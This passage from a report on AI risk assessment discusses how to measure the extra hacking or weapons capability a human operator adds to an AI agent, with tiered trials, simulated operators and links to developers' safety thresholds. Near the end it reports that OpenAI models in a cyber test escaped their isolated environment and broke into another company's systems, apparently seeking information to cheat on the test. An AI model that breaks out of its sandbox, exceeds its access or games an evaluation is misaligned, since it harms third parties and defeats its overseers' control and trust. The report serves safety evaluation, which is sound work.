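| With both, and agreed responsibilities | 0.76 |

Adding colleagues lowered the average unless the team had some structure. In the last row, the participants first wrote down who knew what and who had to approve which actions. In one unstructured session, both colleagues contributed, but nobody checked how the agent used a suggestion, and a wrong criterion ended up in the final answer. These averages have standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07, so the comparisons with the lone agent are uncertain. Still, they suggest that a trial of an organised group should test more than one way of dividing the work.

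This experiment could not show what expertise adds. All the participants ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. The simulated experts had instructions on what to pay attention to, but no knowledge that the agent lacked. To simulate an operator who knows the target, the assessor would have to give the second model private facts, such as a map of the network. Simulating a novice may be harder, because the model has to act as if it lacked knowledge that it has.

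Kotalwar and colleagues present their simulations as a way to find ideas worth testing on people, not as a replacement for people. A study of customer service supports that caution. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then compared them with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake instead of objecting, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. A more capable model did not reliably make the simulation more realistic.

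The researchers also grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers. The average gap ranged from about 10 to 22 percentage points across the models in their main table. Separate groups of people differed from each other by about 8 points, so the best simulations did almost as well as another group of people would. But even a 10-point gap is nearly as large as the 12-point team advantage in the campus contest.

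*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could shift by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. If the same pattern holds for hacking, tests with simulated operators would understate the danger on hard tasks, which matter most. It may not hold, because a customer explains what they want, while an operator also has to notice when the agent is going wrong.

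### Testing the agent as a teammate

An agent's own behaviour also affects how much a person can add. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the 240 tasks of the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark. Each model first works alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and then in a team where one member causes a problem. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score, so a failure reflects its teamwork rather than its general ability.

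The difficult teammate follows a script. AI judges classify the agent's latest message, for example as agreeing or objecting, which determines the teammate's next line. This is less lifelike than a free conversation, but every model faces the same behaviour. An assessor could script an operator in the same way, with fixed replies for when the agent is stuck, asks a question or reports a success it has not achieved.

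The best of 18 models scored 82.2 out of 100, and models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points. Two agents with the same A may therefore have different values of T, even with the same operator.

In one of the eight kinds of task, a teammate holds the fact that decides the answer but does not realise it matters, so the agent has to ask. The leading closed models passed 88% of these tests and the open-weight models passed 30%. The teammate's position closely resembles that of an operator who knows something useful about a target but little about hacking. Such an operator would probably get more from an agent that asks good questions.

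Other results suggest that an operator might hold a hacking agent back by insisting on a bad plan. When a teammate pressed for a poor division of resources, the leading models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs but accepted the poor division in 81%.

An assessor should use the scores for each kind of task rather than the overall score. Models raise their overall score by resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, which would make them worse partners for a criminal. Wu and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether the score predicts how much a model adds to other team tasks. Their teams contained no people, so an assessor can use the benchmark to help choose which agents to test with operators, but not to obtain T.

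### Logs of real use

Developers can see from usage logs when people step in, what they tell the agent and which kinds of help are most common. The logs are a good source of realistic hints, since an assessor can copy what operators write instead of inventing help from the answer key.

A log does not show what would have happened without the person's help. For harmless work such as programming, a developer can sometimes find out by resuming a saved run with and without the person's message, as an assessor can in a trial. This is rarely possible for a real attack because the log does not contain a copy of the victim's network.

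Ordinary users also differ from attackers. A programmer who corrects an agent's code works openly, with full access to the system and nobody trying to stop them. The logs that Cisco Talos and others recovered from criminals represent attackers better, but they come mostly from attackers who made mistakes. Logs can therefore help an assessor design a test, but counting the interventions in them does not measure team advantage.

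### Predicting from benchmark scores

The cheapest substitute would be a formula that turns a model's benchmark scores into an estimate of uplift or team advantage. In the ChatBench study, GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points to 9 when people used the models, so each extra point a model scored alone came with about 0.36 extra points for the team. At that ratio, a model that scored 20 points higher alone would raise the team score by about 7 points. But the ratio comes from two old chatbots answering exam questions, so it is no basis for a forecast about hacking agents.

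A formula can also look accurate without predicting how much the operator adds. Suppose three models have solo scores (A) of 20%, 40% and 60%, and their teams score (T) 30%, 45% and 70%. The correlation between A and T is 0.99, so A seems to predict T very well. But the team advantages (T − A) are 10, 5 and 10 points, and their correlation with A is zero. Tests of such a formula should check whether it predicts T − A.

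Benchmarks that agents have mastered also can't measure further improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so a later model that was much better at working with people would get the same score and the same forecast. Fitting a trustworthy formula would take trials with people on many models, and very few such trials exist.

### Three tiers of testing

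An assessor can combine these methods and use human participants where they add the most information. Kulveit and colleagues proposed starting with solo benchmarks, then moving to simulated users, and then to real participants. The scheme below builds on that sequence.

| Tier | What the assessor runs | Which models | When to go to the next tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Solo tests | The agent alone, once and with extra attempts (A and A⁺) | Every important version | The agent fails tasks that matter but makes some progress on them |
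| 2. Substitutes | Hints, subtasks, expert choice at sticking points, simulated operators | Models that could plausibly gain from an operator | Modest help changes the result, or the substitutes disagree |
| 3. Real participants | Operators who match the profile, with A measured on the same tasks | Models close to release, plus a few chosen at random | – |

A positive result in the second tier is more informative than a negative one. If an agent succeeds after being told which server to attack, an operator who knows that could probably make it succeed too. But if it still fails, a person watching the run might notice something the hint's author missed. The assessor should therefore send some randomly chosen models to the third tier. If the assessor sent only the models that the substitutes had flagged, they would never find out how often the substitutes missed an advantage.

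The third tier can start small. OpenAI had its own experts supervise GPT-6 Astra while the agent looked for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel. According to the system card, a human researcher normally directs such work, pointing the agent at familiar parts of the software and keeping it away from dead ends. But these experts were not allowed to offer any knowledge or ideas, because the aim was to measure autonomy. Astra still succeeded against both targets. It took 29 hours to break into a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release.

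The same experts could have helped the agent in a second set of runs on comparable targets. That would have given a first estimate of T for skilled operators and required little more than their time and some extra computing. A few experts can't represent attackers in general, but these runs could show whether human help makes the agent faster or lets it break targets that it can't break alone.

Larger trials should use the most realistic conditions the assessor can afford, including active defenders. However, Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. Running the cheaper tiers first leaves more money for these larger trials.

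### What would validate a substitute

An assessor would validate a substitute by running it and a trial with real operators on the same tasks, with the same agent and budgets, and comparing the two estimates of T − A. The people who prepare the substitute should finish before they see the results of the human trial, because otherwise they could adjust the hints or the simulated operator until the two estimates matched.

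A simulated operator might match people's average result yet help on the networks where people add nothing and fail on the ones where people add a lot. The assessor should therefore compare the results network by network, and test two separate groups of people to find out how closely any two measurements can be expected to agree. Zhou and colleagues did this with their customers.

Even this check needs many tasks. Suppose the difference between the advantages measured with the substitute and with people has a standard deviation of 20 points across networks. With 12 networks, the 95% interval for the substitute's average error extends about 13 points either way, so an error larger than the advantage itself could go undetected. With 48 networks, the interval extends about 6 points either way.

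The most important figure is how often the substitute misses a benefit from adding people. If people clearly helped on six networks and the substitute detected the benefit on five, it missed one in six. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

The assessor should also include at least one model not used to develop the substitute in the comparison, and repeat the comparison when agents change substantially. The hint that Shao and colleagues tested helped one version of Gemini but hindered a later one, so a substitute that works for current agents may mislead an assessor about later ones.

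## Using a team result in a risk decision

The wording of the capability threshold determines whether a team advantage should change the judgement about a model. Some thresholds concern what a model helps people do, and for these T is the relevant score. Others concern what a model does by itself, and a high team score doesn't show that a model has reached them.

### Help to people or autonomous action

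OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases some thresholds on how much a model helps people and others on what it can do without them. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity, the High level covers automation that removes limits on the scale of attacks. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

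A hacking agent that needs two hints per attack could therefore stay below Critical, no matter how high its team score is. Yet the dangers OpenAI associates with Critical include a catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors", and a lone attacker could supply the two hints. The agent would probably still count as High, which requires strong safeguards before release, but it would not be subject to the additional safeguards that Critical requires during development.

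These definitions may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still using the existing cyber definition on 1 September, when it placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at Critical for the first time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. None covers cybersecurity, for which the company uses the tiers in its system cards. Two concern people making chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other if a well-resourced team could use it to develop new weapons without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. A third threshold covers sabotage by AI systems, which needs no operator. The fourth covers automated research, and a model can meet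 it by replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or by helping to double the pace of progress. Whether a model can replace the staff depends on A, while the pace of progress depends on what staff and AI achieve together.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats misuse as the risk that attackers use a model's abilities to cause harm, and its cyber category concerns models that assist attacks. A human-agent team fits this description. For AI research, Google doesn't expect other groups to try much harder than it does, so it may judge a model partly by how much its own work has accelerated. Google's staff and agents are then the team, so it doesn't have to recruit operators.

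The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also covers both kinds of risk, at least as OpenAI applies it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of its approach under the code. The framework's second cyber tier refers to uplift for small organisations, and its third repeats the Critical definition. Other developers may word their tiers differently. NIST has guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says NIST's approach is to ask how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has.

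| Threshold or guidance | What it refers to | Does a team count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Help to novices | Yes |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Help to experts, or autonomous production | Yes, through help to experts |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automation that lets attacks grow in scale | Yes, unless the operator's work limits the scale |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Mainly autonomous action | No, if the operator has to guide the attack |
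| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Help to people with basic training, or to a well-resourced team | Yes |
| Anthropic, sabotage by AI | Autonomous action | No |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacement of staff, or faster progress | Yes, through faster progress |
| Google, misuse | Help to attackers | Yes |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Both | Depends on the tier |
| NIST guidance | Risk added to an attacker's existing tools | Yes |

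The baseline also varies. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. NIST's approach uses what attackers have now. Suppose people complete 10% of a set of tasks with 2021 tools, 35% with a free public model, and 48% with a new model. Their success rate with the new model is 4.8 times the 2021 baseline but only about 1.4 times the current one. An assessor who needs both figures must also test a group that uses the public model.

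None of these thresholds refers to the team advantage, T − A. The team advantage is useful because developers often have only a solo score when the threshold concerns what people could do with the model. OpenAI tries to approximate everything its assumed attacker could get out of a model by testing with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. These steps do not supply an operator's knowledge, and a measured team advantage can help correct for its absence.

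### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's rules require stronger safeguards once a moderately skilled criminal, working with the agent, can complete at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The agent alone completes 40%. A trial finds a team advantage of 8 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 15.

| Rule | Score to compare with 50% | Are stronger safeguards required? |
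|---|---|---|
| Solo score only | 40% | No |
| Point estimate | 40 + 8 = 48% | No |
| Upper limit of the interval | 40 + 15 = 55% | Yes |
| Fixed margin of 5 points | 40 + 5 = 45% | No |
| Fixed margin of 10 points | 40 + 10 = 50% | Yes |

The team's estimated score is just below the 50% threshold, but the trial can't measure the advantage to within two points. The interval extends 7 points either way, so the standard error is about 3.6 points. If the assessor had no strong expectation before the trial, the chance that the true team score is 50% or more is roughly 29%.

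The choice of rule depends on how the two possible errors compare. Let p be the probability that the team has reached the threshold, and suppose that missing this does M times as much harm as adding safeguards that nobody needed. Adding them is the better choice when

pM > 1 − p, or p > 1/(M + 1)

A developer who uses the point estimate adds safeguards when p is above one half, which makes sense only if the two errors are equally harmful. Using the upper limit of a 95% interval means adding them when p is above 2.5%, which is the right cut-off if M is 39. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the earlier example of choosing a significance level, the cut-off is about 5%, and the developer should treat this model as having crossed the threshold.

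OpenAI's practice is closest to using the upper limit. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did something similar with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it confirmed the designation less than four weeks later.

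Using the upper limit puts a developer at a disadvantage if its trial is small. With 24 operators, the example trial would have an interval of about 16 points either way, so the same estimate would give an upper limit of 64%. A larger trial might not be enough for this model to pass, however. If the estimate stayed at 48%, the interval would have to shrink from 7 points either way to less than 2, which would take about 12 times as much data and could easily cost more than stronger safeguards.

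A fixed margin is quicker because it doesn't require a trial for every model, but somebody has to choose its size. In this example, any margin of 10 points or more triggers the safeguards. OpenAI's governance framework commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure with that commitment.

One way to combine the rules is to set a high default margin and let a developer replace it with the upper limit from a good trial. With a default of 15 points, a developer that ran no trial would have to treat the agent's 40% as 55%. If a trial then gave an upper limit of 9 points, the figure would fall to 49%. Developers would have a reason to run trials but could still make a decision without one.

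The threshold applies to T, so the assessor should calculate T's interval directly from the team runs instead of adding the interval for T − A to the solo score. For a fixed set of tasks, that shortcut is slightly cautious. If the tasks stand for a wider set, the shortcut's interval may be too narrow, because comparing scores on the same tasks removes differences in difficulty from T − A but not from T.

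### If trials take too long

Trials with people may finish too late to inform a release. RAND's chatbot trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and analysis and publication took further time. The agents that later solved all its challenges used models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Agents had therefore already overtaken the chatbot-assisted work the trial measured by the time people read its results.

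Rushing can also lower the quality of tests. According to the change log of its scaling policy (2026), Anthropic finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline and used the delay to get better performance out of the model. It then lengthened the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Those rules have since changed, and the company now publishes a risk report every three to six months.

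A developer can save time by carrying a margin over from an earlier model. In the invented example, the margin's upper limit is 15 points, so a later model should cause concern once its solo score reaches 50 − 15 = 35%. The developer must also allow for progress between assessments. If solo scores rise by 3 points a month and full assessments are three months apart, the level for concern drops to 35 − 9 = 26%. Google's alert thresholds are similarly meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

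A margin measured on one model may be wrong for the next, because Shao and colleagues found that help that works with one model may hinder another. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up, but the company acknowledged in 2024 that it couldn't predict such buffers with confidence using its methods. A margin measured on an old model should therefore be widened for a new one.

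Spot checks can show whether a margin has become badly outdated. Suppose the carried-over margin implies that a team should complete at most 55% of the tasks with the new model. The assessor keeps a few trained operators available, who attempt 12 tasks once each. If the 55% limit is still correct, they would succeed on ten or more only about 4% of the time, so that result should prompt a full trial. But if the true team score had risen to 70%, the check would detect the rise only about a quarter of the time. With 40 runs, a cut-off of 28 successes would have about the same false-alarm rate and detect the rise more than half the time. Even then, a reassuring result would be only weak evidence that the margin still holds.

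OpenAI's process could include such checks. Every model covered by its Preparedness Framework first goes through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can then request "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. A few experts could have finished a small team trial in that time, although a trial with 157 participants would have taken much longer.

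### When to repeat a trial

The frameworks already contain rules for repeating tests. Google requires another full assessment if a new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It judges how much a version has changed by factors such as the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores. A change that made the agent much easier to direct might not show up in any of these. Wu and colleagues found that models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points in teamwork.

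A developer could therefore add some triggers for repeating the human condition. These are suggestions, and the 12-month limit is a judgement:

- The solo score reaches the alarm level.
- The developer changes how people work with the agent, for example by letting one operator direct many agents at once.
- The developer releases the model's weights or allows users to fine-tune it.
- A spot check gives a higher score than the carried-over margin allows.
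- Attackers start to use agents in a way that the last trial did not cover.
- Twelve months have passed since the last full trial.

OpenAI's framework already treats releasing a model's weights and giving new access to fine-tuning as possible reasons to reassess the model. Both matter especially for a team, because an operator who can retrain the agent can help it in ways that messages cannot.

### When to leave people out

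An assessor can reasonably skip tests with a human operator when no plausible team result would change the decision. The clearest case is a model that already reaches the highest relevant threshold alone, as Astra did in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, so adding an operator could not have raised Astra's level. Team runs could still help OpenAI decide which requests to block.

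When it announced Astra's designation, OpenAI summarised the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". The formal definition is stricter because it refers to action without human intervention. An agent that needed a person at one step in ten would fit the summary but not the definition. Developers who rely on an autonomy threshold should log every human intervention so outsiders can see which version the evidence supports.

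A trial with people can also wait if the developer already protects the model as though it had crossed the next threshold, because the result would add little to the decision. OpenAI, for example, applies its framework to releases that might reach a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards report doesn't address. Developers should still test whether their safeguards work against a determined operator.

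A third case is a threshold for the risk that an agent acts against its developer's wishes. An operator's skill is irrelevant to this risk, so A is the score to measure. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cyber test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

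A low solo score alone does not justify skipping the human condition. In the coding study by Luo and colleagues, the agent alone passed fewer than 1% of attempts, but people working with it passed 31%. An assessor should skip the human condition only if a recent trial on similar tasks suggests that even a large team advantage would leave T well below the threshold.

### What attackers need besides ability

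Both A and T measure technical ability, which is only part of risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that assessing risk also requires estimating how often attackers would use an ability and how much harm would follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more targets, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection.

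Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money. Experiments had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An industry group recorded a gradual rise in attacks until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails probably wasn't what limited phishing. They acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

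They add that researchers may have tested the wrong skill. The security researcher Cormac Herley argued that scammers make some emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a model that writes more convincing emails could score higher on a test but be less useful to the scammer.

Their paper dates from January 2025, and attackers have since adopted AI much more widely. The low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies shows that technical ability can have serious practical consequences. But there was no sign that he made money, which fits the argument that a successful break-in is only one step towards a profitable crime.

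A team trial addresses part of the criticism because it can measure an operator's time. Suppose a new model leaves T at 48% but halves the hours an operator needs for each attack. One person could then attempt twice as many attacks in the same time, doubling the expected number of successes. This change would not cross a threshold of 50% on a task set, but it might cross OpenAI's High cyber threshold, which concerns limits on scale. Assessors should report operator hours and cost per success alongside T.

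A trial cannot show whether criminals will trust the tool, launder the proceeds or accept the risk of arrest, so judging those limits requires other evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to describe specific attackers, the stages of their attacks and the likely damage, and to identify the bottlenecks where AI would help most. A small team advantage could matter a great deal if operators in a trial get past the main bottleneck, but even a large one may add little risk if the model helps only with a step that was never a bottleneck.

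### What regulators could require

Gaps in companies' thresholds can spread into public rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. If an autonomy threshold doesn't specify how to treat an agent that needs an occasional hint, a regulator that copies the threshold will copy that gap too.

One possible remedy is to require developers to report uplift. CSIS recommends something close to this for the United States. It wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to coordinate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. It also wants agencies that buy advanced AI systems to require recurring evaluations, with further assessment after material changes in performance.

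A duty to report uplift alone would leave out A, and so hide cases where the agent does better without people. A developer could also choose an easy baseline, or run a trial too small to find anything and report "no significant uplift". A more useful rule would require:

- H, A and T on the same tasks, with raw counts and intervals
- the operators' skills, training and working hours
- the help they gave, and whether safeguards were on
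- the largest team advantage that the trial could not rule out
- the margin the developer used for any condition it did not test

The last item would let a developer report that it had run no human trial, as long as it stated what it assumed instead. Not every release would then have to wait for months of testing, and readers could compare the assumption with results from other models. A regulator could limit the duty to models whose solo score plus the default margin reaches a threshold, which would spare developers of weaker models the expense.

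Publishing everything would also help attackers, who could learn from detailed logs which hints make an agent more dangerous. Developers could publish the scores and give the logs only to the regulator or an approved reviewer. Similarly, Anthropic already gives outside reviewers a version of some of its risk reports with few redactions, and the reviewers publish their own assessment. Its policy bars organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from doing the reviews. A regulator would need to apply the same rule to anyone who checks a team trial, because a small change in the choice of operators or tasks can move the result across a threshold.
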